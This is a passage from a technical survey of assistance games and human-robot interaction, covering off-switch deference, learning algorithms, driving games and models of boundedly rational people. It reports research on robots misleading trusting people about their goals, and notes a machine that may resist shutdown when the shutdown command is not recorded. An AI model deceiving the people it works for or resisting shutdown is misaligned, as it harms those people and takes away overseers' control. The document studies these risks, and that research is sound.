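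where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. Implementing x is worth μ and keeping the status quo is worth 0. For μ = 1, deferring is worth:

| Machine's uncertainty | Rational person (τ = 0) | Noisy person (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| σ = 1 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| σ = 2 | 1.40 | 1.26 |

Benavoli and colleagues' main proposition covers the four cases in the table. If the machine is certain, deferring ties with the best direct choice when the person is rational and is never best when the person is noisy. If the machine is uncertain, deferring is always best when the person is rational. When the person is noisy, whether deferring is best depends on the parameter values. In the table, the machine acts at σ = 1 and defers at σ = 2.

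These are the conclusions of the original off-switch analysis, but the machine's uncertainty now comes from what the person has told it. Each informative comparison therefore tends to reduce σ, and after enough of them from a noisy person, the machine will stop asking.

The proposition suggests that a machine that keeps only its best guess at the utility function will never defer to a noisy person. Benavoli and colleagues checked this with 1,000 simulated utility functions, generating 30 noisy comparisons for each and giving them to four machines. One machine kept only a point estimate, while the others also tracked their uncertainty. The machine with the point estimate never deferred. The other three differed little from one another, although their approximations varied in quality. The result follows directly from the mathematics, so the simulation mainly confirms that rough estimates of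 uncertainty are enough to restore deference. The researchers counted the machines' decisions but did not measure how much the person gained from them.

### Costly and dishonest messages

Messages have carried no penalty so far, but Benavoli and colleagues then add one for each comparison the person makes, and another if the machine defers. The penalty for comparisons already made is the same whatever the machine does next, so only the extra penalty affects its decision. A machine with no uncertainty now never defers, even to a rational person, because it would incur the penalty and learn nothing. An uncertain machine defers only if the expected benefit exceeds the extra penalty. In the table, deferring to a rational person gains 0.40 at σ = 2 but only 0.08 at σ = 1, so an extra penalty of 0.1 would stop the machine from deferring at σ = 1.

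Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalise messages. The size of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary, though, because they set it as a fraction of the absolute utility of the status quo, which depends on where the utility scale has its zero.

In the basic game, each type can send only the honest message, so the person doesn't choose what to say. Benavoli and colleagues also claim that a person who could choose would still be honest because the machine shares the person's goals, but shared goals don't guarantee honesty. The office worker with θ = 0.49 prefers two staples to one of each, and a machine given only that information would make 90 staples. A comparison shows which option is better but not by how much, so a person with few messages to send may do better by misreporting a weak preference.

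They mention one exception. If a person knows that noise will make them pick the worse option at the end, they may want to make the machine believe that this option is better. This makes sense only if the noise is part of what the person wants, because if it is an error, misleading the machine just gets them the worse option sooner.

The machine also has to decide what to propose. In their December 2025 follow-up, Benavoli and colleagues compare three rules. The machine can propose the option that would be worth most if the person then chose perfectly, the option the person is most likely to accept, or the option that is worth most after allowing for the person's mistakes. They call the second rule "corporate" because it can lead to many rounds of small improvements, which suits a company that charges by use. Even a machine that knew a rational person's utility function exactly could follow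 this rule by suggesting any improvement, however slight.

### Options the person cannot rank

Asking someone to compare two options assumes that they can. Benavoli and colleagues first consider a person who cannot tell two options apart when their utilities are close, and who may say so instead of guessing. Allowing for this barely changes their conclusions about deferring.

The problem is more serious when a person has several aims and no fixed way to trade them off. A new flight may be cheaper but longer, so that it is better by d₁ on cost and better by d₂ on comfort, where d₂ is negative. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that a person who must choose anyway puts a weight w on cost and 1 − w on comfort. The weight varies a little each time around an average t. The weighted difference is

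$$w d_1 + (1-w) d_2 = d_2 + w(d_1 - d_2)$$

If w has a standard deviation of κ and is roughly Gaussian, the person chooses the new flight with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{t d_1 + (1-t) d_2}{\kappa\,|d_1 - d_2|}\right)$$

This looks like an ordinary noisy choice, except that the noise grows with the conflict between the two aims. With t = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, if the new flight is better by 3 on cost and worse by 2 on comfort, its average advantage is 0.5 and the person chooses it 84 per cent of the time. If it is better by 0.6 on cost and 0.4 on comfort, its average advantage is the same, but the person always chooses it because no weighting favours the old flight.

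A machine that assumed a single utility function would conclude that the person in the first case makes mistakes. If it was also certain of that function, it would stop deferring to them. Benavoli and colleagues argue that developers create this problem when they train language models on forced comparisons between two answers. They recommend letting people say they cannot rank the options, and learning several utility functions instead of one.

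With this change, they prove that an uncertain machine has no direct choice that is better than deferring to a rational person on all possible aims at once. If the new flight is cheaper but longer, then booking it, keeping the old one and deferring may each be better on some aim, so deferring is consistent with the proof but not required by it. A designer would still need a rule for such cases, and asking the person is an obvious candidate.

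The follow-up also considers messages that contain a command to shut down. If the training data do not record when people gave that command, the machine learns only whether they usually preferred it on or off, and may try to keep itself in that state. Benavoli and colleagues give the command strict priority, so the machine compares tasks only among the options that obey it. A fixed bonus for obeying would not solve the problem, because enough valuable tasks could outweigh it. The machine cannot treat this command as evidence to weigh against its other beliefs, as it can with a refusal in the off-switch game.

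### Learning to work together

All these results assume that the person and the machine already understand each other's strategies. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, ask whether the two players can learn to work together well by playing repeatedly. Their game lasts T rounds. In each round, the person has a preference θ, which may differ from the last round's, and takes an action. The machine sees the action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1.

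They measure success by assistance regret, which compares the players' total reward with what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned:

$$\text{Regret}_\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi_P,\, \pi_M} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_P, \pi_M; \theta_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

A strategy π_P for the person maps each preference to an action, a strategy π_M for the machine maps each of the person's actions to a response, and r_t is the reward the players get in round t. At α = 1, the players' reward is compared with the full reward of the best possible pair of strategies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' algorithms work for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so in the long run the players' average reward is at least 63 per cent of the best pair's.

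This fraction comes from a well-known coverage problem. Suppose the person has k buttons, each button calls up one service, and each service satisfies a certain set of wishes. The problem is to choose the k services that together satisfy the most wishes. A simple method is to keep adding the service that satisfies the most remaining wishes. Each addition closes at least 1/k of the gap to the best possible total, so after k additions the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of that total, which is less than 1/e of it.

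No efficient method can guarantee a better fraction unless some problems that computer scientists believe are hard turn out to be easy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to assistance games by showing that any efficient algorithm that beat it there would also beat it on the coverage problem. The limit holds even though the two players want the same thing.

The basic algorithms have regret that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. The players can do better if they agree beforehand on a code in which the person uses a string of actions to tell the machine which strategy to adopt. Regret then grows only as √T, and halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on √T.

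The person works out which pair of strategies would have done well so far, plays their half of that pair, and rarely switches. The machine learns by trial and error how to respond to each of the person's actions, and adapts quickly when the person switches strategy. Earlier algorithms, including Malik and colleagues' method and the more recent AssistanceZero, do well in tests but lack guarantees of this kind.

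These guarantees rely on two assumptions that may fail in practice. The machine must see the reward, which is how satisfied the person was, after every round. And the sequence of preferences must not depend on the players' past behaviour. If an adversary could choose each preference after studying their past play, then with three possible preferences and two signals, the players could lose at least 1/6 per round forever. The best fixed pair would satisfy at least two preferences in three, but the adversary could always pick one that the players would satisfy at most half the time.

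### Whether people would play this way

The main objection to this approach is that people may not compute such an equilibrium or follow it. For this reason, Dragan declined to model people as solving a game, and the researchers who developed assistance games share some of her doubts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their reduction treats both players as programmable, which is "clearly infeasible in reality". Fisac and colleagues say that rationality and prior coordination are substantial assumptions to make about people.

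One reply is that people already teach and interpret each other in this way. Fisac and colleagues took their model from research by Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths on how people choose examples for a learner who knows they are teaching. They also expect people to settle on obvious conventions, such as pressing the blue button for the blue object. The research is good evidence that people can teach, but it comes from people teaching other people, and a user may know much less about what a machine believes and how it learns.

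Fisac and colleagues treat the person's misjudgements of the machine's beliefs as part of the noise. This works if the person is roughly right and sometimes errs in either direction, but it works badly for someone who has forgotten that the machine is learning, because their actions differ consistently from a teacher's. A pragmatic machine would then interpret actions as hints when the person didn't intend them that way.

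It may also be enough for only one side to reason strategically. In the office example, the machine expected ordinary expert behaviour, and the person still gained by teaching it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that experienced users of such systems will learn to do this, and suggest the theory could help train better teachers. The machine then doesn't have to reason strategically, but the person has to know how it learns.

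The computation is difficult for machines too. Even with Malik and colleagues' shortcut, finding an optimal plan for a POMDP can take impractically long as the task grows. The experiments that support these models also used simulated people, who chose exactly as the model assumed. The 97 per cent success rate in the cooking game therefore shows how well a pragmatic machine would do with a person who teaches as its model assumes.

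## When the person and the machine want different things

A self-driving car and the driver in the next lane both want to avoid a crash, but each would rather the other slowed down. Dragan gives the person and the machine separate reward functions for cases like this. If s is the state of the world, h the person's action and a the machine's, their totals over T steps are

$$R_P = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_P(s_t, h_t, a_t; \theta_P), \qquad R_M = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_M(s_t, h_t, a_t; \theta_M)$$

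Each player's reward depends on what both of them do, and neither necessarily knows the other's θ. The assistance game is the special case in which the two rewards are equal. Without that restriction, the game is general-sum.

### Leaders and followers

Suppose a machine wants to change lanes in front of a person. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the machine's first:

| | Person yields | Person continues |
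|---|---|---|
| Machine merges | 1, 0 | −10, −10 |
| Machine waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a plan and the other responds. If the machine leads, it works out the person's best response to each possible plan and then picks the plan that turns out best for itself:

$$h^*(a) = \arg\max_h R_P(h, a), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a R_M(h^*(a), a)$$

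Here the machine merges and the person yields. If the person leads, they continue and the machine waits.

Dragan and her collaborators learned the drivers' reward function by inverse reinforcement learning, then used this model for a simulated car. The car sometimes merged in front of people who had room to slow down. At an intersection, it backed up slightly to encourage a person to go first. In a driving-simulator study, it earned a higher reward than a car that treated people as moving obstacles, although this was the car's own reward, not the other driver's.

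The calculation is demanding because it puts one optimisation inside another, as the survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes. It also assumes the follower responds perfectly. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026), which predicts when drivers will cut in, relaxes this assumption by making the follower noisily rational, as in a quantal response equilibrium. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) uses the same kind of follower and has the leader infer the follower's costs.

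A little noise in the person's choices can change the leader's decision. In the example, merging is worthwhile only if the person continues less than one time in 11, which requires the noise level β to be below about 4.3. The average payoff from merging is 0.93 at β = 2 but −0.31 at β = 5.

Drivers on a real road don't tell each other who is leading. *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards* (2020) describes a similar lane change in which both drivers think they are the leader, and they crash. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) treats the person's role as hidden and changeable. The machine estimates the probability that the person is leading or following, updates it by Bayes' rule, and accounts for how its own movements affect that role.

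### A mistake or another equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium does not require a leader, but the lane change has two such equilibria in which neither player randomises. Either the machine merges and the person yields, or the machine waits and the person continues. Neither equilibrium is better for both players, so they cannot choose between them by rationality alone.

Suppose both decide at the same moment, and the person continues. If the person expected the machine to merge, continuing was a very bad choice, and with β = 2 the person would make it only about one time in 150. If the person expected the machine to wait, they would continue 62 per cent of the time. A machine that initially assigned equal probability to the two expectations should now assign 99 per cent probability to the person having expected it to wait.

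A machine that considered only the equilibrium in which it merges would have to explain the same choice as a rare slip or a strange preference. In Wängberg and colleagues' model, the choice would be attributed to the anti-rational type. But the person's utility function and reasoning may both be ordinary.

In a third equilibrium, the machine merges one time in 11 and the person yields ten times in 11. A person playing this equilibrium sometimes continues, and doing so is not an error. *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models* (2025) allows for this by treating observed actions as samples from a distribution of intended behaviour.

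### Inferring the equilibrium from movement

In 2020, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues developed a way for a machine to infer which equilibrium the people around it are playing (*Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*). In their main example, a machine and two people cross an open space, and each tries to reach a goal with little effort, at low speed and without a collision.

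They look for local equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing their strategy slightly. With two players there are two kinds, depending on who goes first, and the player who goes first does slightly better. With three players there are eight kinds. The players can all circle clockwise, all circle anticlockwise, or pass through the middle in any of six orders.

The machine proceeds as follows:

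1. It draws 50 random sets of starting strategies and solves the game from each, which gives 50 candidate equilibria with equal weights.
2. Every 0.1 seconds, it updates each candidate's solution and predicts the state x̂ that everyone should have reached.
3. It observes the actual state x and multiplies each candidate's weight by p(x | x̂), a Gaussian density centred on the prediction.
4. It combines candidates that have converged on the same equilibrium.
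5. It plays its own part in the candidate with the most weight.

One observation usually reveals little. Peters and colleagues use a variance of 0.1, so if one candidate predicts a position exactly and another misses by 0.1 units, the odds between them shift by 5 per cent. After 50 such steps, which take five seconds, the odds have shifted by a factor of 12.

Across 100 simulated crossings, this machine lowered the costs of all three players compared with one that chose an equilibrium at random and kept to it. It ran in real time with three players, but with five players and 150 candidates a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average.

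The task was easier than it would be in a real crowd because the simulated people had already agreed on an equilibrium of the same game the machine was solving, and the machine knew their goals. Peters and colleagues justify assuming this agreement by saying that people can communicate through subtle cues, but they did not test the method on people. The method also can't identify an equilibrium that none of the random starting strategies leads to.

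### Norms and personalities

People may have predictable ways of choosing between equilibria. Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, studied a person and a machine who each move an object across a shared table with a robot arm. They borrow the term "parallel play" from psychology, where it describes children playing beside each other but not together. Their model gives each equilibrium e the probability

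$$P(e) \propto P_{\text{norm}}(e)\, P_{\text{personality}}(e), \qquad P_{\text{norm}}(e) \propto \exp\left(-\lambda \min_i c_i(e)\right)$$

where cᵢ(e) is the time player i needs to finish. The norm favours the equilibrium in which somebody finishes soonest, so the player with the shortest clear path tends to go first. A selfish person may ignore this norm and expect the machine to give way. The model represents such differences by a personality θ with two values, each favouring the equilibria that are better for one of the players.

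To infer θ, the machine first samples eight plans for each player, simulates all 64 pairs, and finds the equilibria. It discards any equilibrium that is worse for both players than another. Once the arms start moving, it compares their path so far with each of the original equilibria:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{path}) = \sum_{e_0} P(\theta \mid e_0)\, P(e_0 \mid \text{path}), \qquad P(e_0 \mid \text{path}) \propto \exp\left(-\lambda'\, \text{distance}(e_0, \text{path})\right)$$

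The machine then finds the equilibria available from the current position, weights them by the norm and the inferred personality θ, and plays its part in the most probable one. It needs θ because all the new plans start where the old path ends, so it can't use the old path to distinguish between them directly.

In 30 trials with simulated partners, the method had fewer than half as many collisions as the norm alone and was slightly faster. A defensive machine that usually waited for its partner was even safer, but much slower.

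The results with people were less encouraging. Six participants each completed six trials with the new method, six with a selfish machine and six with a defensive one. The new method was about as fast as the selfish machine, while the defensive machine took 36 per cent longer than the selfish one. Bansal and colleagues had predicted that the new method would be safer than the selfish machine, but it triggered the most safety stops of the three.

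The study was too small for significance tests. Over time, safety stops became rarer with the selfish and defensive machines but not with the one that kept adapting, probably because people learned what to expect from the first two. The machine could also move faster than the participants, which may have encouraged them to wait for the selfish one.

People also infer a machine's strategy, so a machine that adapts may be harder to work with than a predictable one. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) studies this problem in repeated leader-follower games.

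### When the goals are unknown as well

Peters et al. and Bansal et al. assume that the machine knows everyone's goals. More recent work on inverse games infers the goals by finding those that would make the observed behaviour an equilibrium. Jain, Liu et al. (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, study a driver who approaches an intersection and will either go straight or turn left across the machine's path. Before the driver reaches the intersection, both goals explain the car's movement equally well, but the usual method still returns a single best-fitting goal, which may be almost arbitrary.

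Jain and colleagues instead trained a neural network to produce a probability distribution over goals. During training, a game solver turned each proposed goal into the movement it would cause, and the network learned from how well this matched the observed movement. They ran 1,500 simulated trials. In the most dangerous ones, the other driver turned left and arrived first:

| How the machine treats the driver's goal | Collision rate |
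|---|---|
| Single best-fitting goal, ignoring prior probabilities | 17.05% |
| Most probable goal from the learned distribution | 0.78% |
| Full learned distribution | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from better inference, since even a single goal taken from the learned distribution prevented nearly all the collisions. However, the simulated driver was rational and played the same kind of game that the machine solved.

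Some behaviour does not reveal a goal. When Jain and colleagues simulated a driver stuck behind a slower car, the inferred distribution over the driver's desired speed correctly stayed broad. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) proposes that a machine should handle ambiguity by choosing actions that lead people to reveal their goals sooner, while it still makes progress on its own task.

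People also differ in how far ahead they plan. In *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games*, Armstrong, Park and colleagues (2024) infer this from players' behaviour and report that doing so makes their models of the players 33 per cent more accurate.

### A reward that changes as the person learns

A person and a machine may share a goal but still act on different rewards because the person doesn't know what the machine can do. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, study a person and a robot clearing a table. The robot may knock a bin off the table when it reaches for the nearest bottle, and it can't lift the farther bottle until someone empties it. The person knows neither fact. The true payoff to both is the number of objects that end up in the bins:

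| Robot's action | Person clears cups | Also moves bin | Also moves bin and empties bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The robot moves first, and the person chooses the best response given what they believe the payoffs are. At first, the person just clears the cups. After each round, there is a probability α that the person learns the true payoffs in the row the robot played; otherwise they learn nothing. As in Wängberg and colleagues' model, the person maximises a reward that changes at random, but here the changes are permanent and always bring that reward closer to the true payoffs.

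With α = 0.9 and three rounds, the robot should try to pick up both bottles every time. Its expected reward is 0 in the first round, 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 in the second and 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 in the third, for a total of 7.56. Failing at first is worthwhile because it teaches the person to empty the bottle.

A robot that assumes people learn the whole table from one failure will start with the nearest bottle, because that failure loses less. It expects this plan to yield 1 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 8.56. But the person has learned only to move the bin, so the second round also fails and the plan yields 1 + 0 + 3.6 = 4.6.

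Nikolaidis and colleagues tested both robots with 60 people. The robot that expected partial learning earned 42 per cent more than the other when it had to infer what people had learned, and 52 per cent more when the experimenter asked them after each round. The assumed learning rate was too high. In one condition, only 73 per cent of participants responded correctly in the second round, though all of them did by the third.

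If the robot can see what the person has learned, its best plan once they have learned a row is to play the best row they know until the end. Teaching a better row is most valuable early, when more rounds are left to benefit from it, so if it wasn't worth doing before, it won't be later.

### Taking advantage of trust

Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot fails on purpose to give the person an accurate picture. A machine with different interests may prefer to give a false one. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, consider a machine that knows both players' goals and a person who knows only their own. They compare four assumptions the machine can make:

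- **Conservative:** the person already knows the machine's goal.
- **Optimistic:** the machine can convince the person that it has any goal it likes.
- **Rational:** the person learns from the machine's actions and knows that it may be trying to influence them.
- **Trusting:** the person learns from the machine's actions but assumes that it acts as a conservative machine would.

The trusting person resembles Fisac and colleagues' literal machine, which interprets people's actions as though they were not trying to teach it anything.

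In Losey and Sadigh's example, a person and a machine set a table in two trips. On each trip, one of them can bring up to two plates. Every plate on the table is worth 1 to both, but carrying n plates at once costs the machine θn² and the person 0.25n². The machine's true θ is 0.2. The person doesn't know this, but thinks that θ is probably low:

| Assumption about the person | Machine's plates, by trip | Person's plates, by trip | Machine's payoff | Person's payoff |
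|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Optimistic | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Rational | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

A second plate raises the penalty for a trip from θ to 4θ, so a conservative machine brings two whenever θ is below 1/3. If the machine brings only one, a trusting person concludes that θ is between 1/3 and 1, and carries two plates on the next trip. The machine gains 0.4 by misleading the person, who loses 2.

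A rational person would realise that the machine might be bluffing. Bluffing gives the machine 3 − θ and carrying everything gives it 4 − 8θ, so any machine with θ above 1/7 has a reason to bluff. The person already thought a low θ likely, so one plate is not enough to convince them that θ is above 1/3.

Being rational does not always protect the person, though. If they initially consider every θ between 0 and 1.5 equally likely, their average estimate after seeing one plate is 4/7, even allowing for bluffs, so they still carry the other two plates.

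Misleading someone can also help them. In a simulation where a person and a machine push a table, the machine first pulled it the wrong way to convince the person to take over, and both ended up with lower costs than under the conservative or optimistic assumption. But when the simulated person did not learn from the machine's actions, pulling the table away could waste effort and leave the machine worse off.

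Losey and Sadigh then asked ten people to balance a simulated pendulum with a machine's help. One version of the machine always helped, and the other began by unbalancing the pendulum. The second version made people do more of the work, but the pendulum stayed upright for less time. People were more likely to think, wrongly, that this version's goal was not to keep the pendulum upright, yet they reported understanding the two versions about equally well.

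The experimenters wrote the unbalancing strategy by hand, taking inspiration from the trusting model, so the study does not test the model's exact predictions. It does suggest that people can draw the wrong conclusion about a machine's goal without noticing. Losey and Sadigh see a use for this method in rehabilitation, where patients may rely too much on a robot's help, but it would also work for a machine whose goals were bad for the person.

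### When both sides misjudge each other

Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, describe two drivers who get stuck side by side because each is wrong about which lane the other wants. An observer who assumes the drivers know each other's goals may conclude that both want to stay where they are. The paper's method instead infers both each driver's goal and each driver's estimate of the other's goal.

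In a simulated lane change, the method eventually showed that mistaken beliefs about what the other driver wanted had caused the deadlock. The ordinary method could not show this. At first, the method settled on wrong estimates of those beliefs that explained the deadlock just as well. One estimate never fully reached the true value, because once the cars had separated, what one driver thought the other wanted no longer affected how either drove.

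## Rational choice from wrong beliefs or limited thinking

The two drivers stuck side by side chose sensibly, given what each thought the other wanted. In many ordinary errors, someone holds a false belief, misjudges a risk, forgets what they saw or stops planning too early, and then makes a reasonable choice on that basis. Their utility function hasn't changed, and they did what they meant to do. To learn what they want, a machine also has to work out what they believe and how they think.

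### A walk to a closed café

A person leaves the office for lunch. A noodle café and a burger bar are to the left, and a salad bar is to the right. The café closed permanently yesterday, and the machine's data include the closure. Based on past lunches, the machine assigns an 80 per cent probability to the person preferring noodles, then salad, then burgers, and 20 per cent to burgers, then salad, then noodles. Each option is worth 2 more than the next, and β = 1. The person turns left.

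If the machine's human model leaves out beliefs, it treats the person as knowing about the closure too. A noodle lover who knew would prefer the salad bar and turn left only 12 per cent of the time, while a burger lover would turn left 88 per cent of the time. The machine therefore concludes that the person probably wants a burger:

$$P(\text{burgers} \mid \text{left}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.88}{0.2 \times 0.88 + 0.8 \times 0.12} = 0.65$$

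If the machine assigns a 90 per cent chance that the person hasn't heard the news, it expects a noodle lover to turn left with probability 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.80, and the probability that the person wants noodles stays at 79 per cent. Noodles remain the more likely goal as long as the machine assigns more than about a 13 per cent chance that the person hasn't heard.

The first machine would order a burger, and the second would mention that the café has closed. A noodle lover who heard this would turn round, but someone with a passing craving for burgers would keep walking. A false belief therefore predicts that the person will turn round at the news, and a random change of preference does not. *MindHelper* (2026), a robot benchmark, also tests when to step in. It requires the robot to ignore a false belief until the belief gets in the person's way, as when a man can't find an apple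 that is now in the refrigerator.

The café example adapts one from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015). In the original, a simulated person takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian café. The machine infers the person's utilities, beliefs, impatience and noise level together. The route is evidence that the person likes noodles if they probably thought the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if they knew it was closed.

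The person may also take the long route because the short one passes a doughnut shop. Evans and colleagues model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward d days away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, so the person plans to wait for the $110 and then switches to the $100 when day 30 arrives. A naive person sets out for the vegetarian café by the short route, expecting to resist the doughnuts, and gives in at the shop. A sophisticated person foresees this and takes the long route.

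In one test, the simulated person ate doughnuts on two occasions and took the detour to the vegetarian café on a third. A model without temptation infers a preference for doughnuts, because the person chose them more often. The model with temptation gave a 59 per cent probability to a preference for the vegetarian café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points, so the human judges may have been evenly split. The model with temptation assumes that people's plans for lunch are a better guide to their preferences than what they choose at the doughnut counter.

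### Wrong ideas about how a device responds

People can be wrong about what their actions do. Someone new to a boat turns the wheel too late because they expect the boat to respond like a car. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that such a person steers almost optimally for a boat that responds the way they expect. The equations are nearly the same as Rust's for the bus manager, except that the next state s′ comes from the person's imagined dynamics T̂ instead of the real ones.

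Inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the dynamics as known and looks for the reward function. Reddy and colleagues first do the reverse, watching a person attempt tasks with known goals and searching for the believed dynamics T̂ that make the person's actions most likely. One task is not enough, because any actions could be explained by supposing the person believed that every button led straight to the target. Several tasks with different targets rule this out, since the same T̂ has to explain the person's actions in all of them.

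Once the machine has learned T̂, it can work out where the person expected their action to lead and take the real action that comes closest to that result. In a simulated grid, one person's buttons were scrambled, so that "left" might move them down. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards for this person, but it recovered accurate ones once it used the learned T̂. A method that learned the rewards and the imagined dynamics at the same time did much worse, although still better than guessing.

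Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and played as if gravity were weaker than it was. The version of the game that best explained their play ran more slowly than the real one. When the machine translated their actions from the slow game to the real one, they landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

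This is good evidence that the translation helps, but weaker evidence that the players held a false belief. A player who understood the speed perfectly but couldn't react in time might crash in similar ways, and would also benefit from a slower craft. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but find them too hard to think through, and so plan with a simpler version.

### Distorted risks

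People also misjudge chances. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, gave robots a human model based on cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman developed to describe how people choose between gambles. The theory changes both the rewards and the probabilities:

$$v(R) = \begin{cases} R^{\alpha} & R \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-R)^{\alpha'} & R < 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

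When α is below 1, each extra unit of reward adds less than the last. When λ is above 1, losses count for more than equal gains. When γ is below 1, small probabilities look larger than they are and large ones look smaller. Losses have their own γ. For a gamble with several prizes, ranked from best to worst, the weight on the second-best is w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁), and so on. Kwon and colleagues rescale the weights to add up to 1, calculate the distorted value of each option, and put those values into the noisily rational rule.

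In their cup-stacking task, a person and a robot arm build a tower together. A stable tower always earns 20 points. An unstable one earns 105 points if it stands but collapses 80 per cent of the time, so it earns 21 on average. Under the ordinary noisily rational rule, the person chooses the stable tower at most half the time, whatever the value of β, but people in the laboratory built it in 75 per cent of trials.

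Prospect theory can explain this, but it doesn't necessarily predict it. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for gains were α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61. With these values, w(0.2) is 0.26, the unstable tower is worth 0.26 × 105^0.88 ≈ 15.7, and the stable one is worth 20^0.88 ≈ 14.0, so the theory predicts that most people will gamble. With γ unchanged, it predicts a preference for the stable tower only if α is below about 0.81. The explanation therefore depends on fitting the parameters to the people in the study.

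The driving study asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for a late return. Most chose to stop whether the light had a 95 per cent or a 5 per cent chance of turning red, although stopping was the worse choice on average at 5 per cent. When one option was much better than the other, people chose it 93 per cent of the time. The two human models fitted the choices equally well at 95 per cent, but prospect theory fitted much better at 5 per cent. The difference could matter for a self-driving car that is waiting to turn left across the driver's path and has to predict whether the driver will stop.

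These comparisons favour the more flexible model, because the researchers fitted each model to the same choice frequencies that they used to judge it. In a fairer follow-up test with 17 people, they fitted the models to each person's behaviour in one maze and tested them in another, and prospect theory again did better overall. In the test maze, most people made two choices that a single level of caution could not produce. Twelve of the 17 tried for a 5 per cent chance of 25 points over a certain 2, which was too bold, and 15 turned down a small risk of losing 10 points that was worth taking.

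The practical benefit also appeared when ten participants built towers with both versions of the robot. The version with the ordinary rule often reached for the cup the person wanted, because it wrongly predicted that they would build the unstable tower. Participants finished faster with the prospect-theory version, and the robot's arm travelled less.

Whether caution is a mistake matters for working out what someone wants, though not for predicting which cup they will pick up. A person who takes a certain 20 points over a gamble worth 21 on average may value the second 20 points less than the first, which is rational under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. The function v could therefore be part of the person's utility, while w, which distorts the odds, looks more like an error. A machine that corrected for both would take risks on behalf of people who had good reasons to avoid them.

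### Stopping too soon

A person with correct beliefs can still choose badly if working out the best option takes too long. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes someone in a maze who walks to an orange star when it is easy to find, but settles for a blue one when the route to the orange star is harder to work out, even though it covers no greater distance. The noisily rational rule can't explain the difference, because the value of each star is the same in both mazes. A limit on how far ahead the person searches can explain it, and a machine with information about that limit could help by giving the person a hint at the first turning.

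Their model gives the person a budget n, the number of steps of thinking they do before acting. The budget varies from one decision to the next, with a distribution P(n | η) that depends on the person or group. The machine looks for the reward R and the parameters η that make the observed actions most likely, where

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_n P(n \mid \eta)\, P(a \mid s; R, n)$$

The machine has to simulate the person's thinking for every possible budget, but it can do this in one run if it models that thinking as an "anytime" algorithm, which can stop at any point and give its best answer so far. For example, a search 20 moves deep also produces the answers for 1 to 19 moves along the way.

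Jacob and colleagues tested the idea on three tasks, and measured how often each model predicted the right answer:

| Task | What the model predicts | Best noise-based rival | Budget model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with five exits | Next move | 20% | 44% |
| Naming colours, players grouped by skill | Colour the speaker meant | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Naming colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | Colour the speaker meant | 83.5% | 82.7% |
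| Chess, players grouped by rating | Next move | 43.8% | 44.2% |

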